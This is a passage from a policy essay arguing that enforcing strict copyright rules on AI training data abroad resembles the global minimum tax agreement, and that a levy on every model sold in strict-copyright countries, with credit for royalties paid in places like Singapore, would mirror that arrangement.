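Copyright rules lack several features that make this possible. Tax authorities can calculate a shortfall from a company's accounts, while the EU sees only a summary of the training data and would struggle to prove what a developer copied in Singapore. Also, if the Commission fines a developer, neither authors nor the permissive state receives any of the money, so Singapore would gain nothing by tightening its law.

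A closer equivalent would be a levy on every model sold in the strict countries, wherever its developer trained it, with a credit for royalties already paid elsewhere. If the levy on a model were €10 million and Singapore collected €4 million for authors, the strict countries would collect the remaining €6 million. Singapore could then raise its own charge to €10 million without making itself less attractive to developers who sell in those countries. The strict countries could collect the levy without proving that a developer had copied any particular book, but copyright owners would lose the right to refuse use of their work, which many of them value more than the money.

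The tax agreement also has a weakness that a copyright agreement would share. The United States objected to foreign governments taxing its companies under the agreement, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from its main cross-border rules. Those groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in places like Singapore. A coalition with strict copyright rules could therefore get a small permissive state to comply more easily than it could bind American companies, and most frontier models come from American companies that train in the United States.
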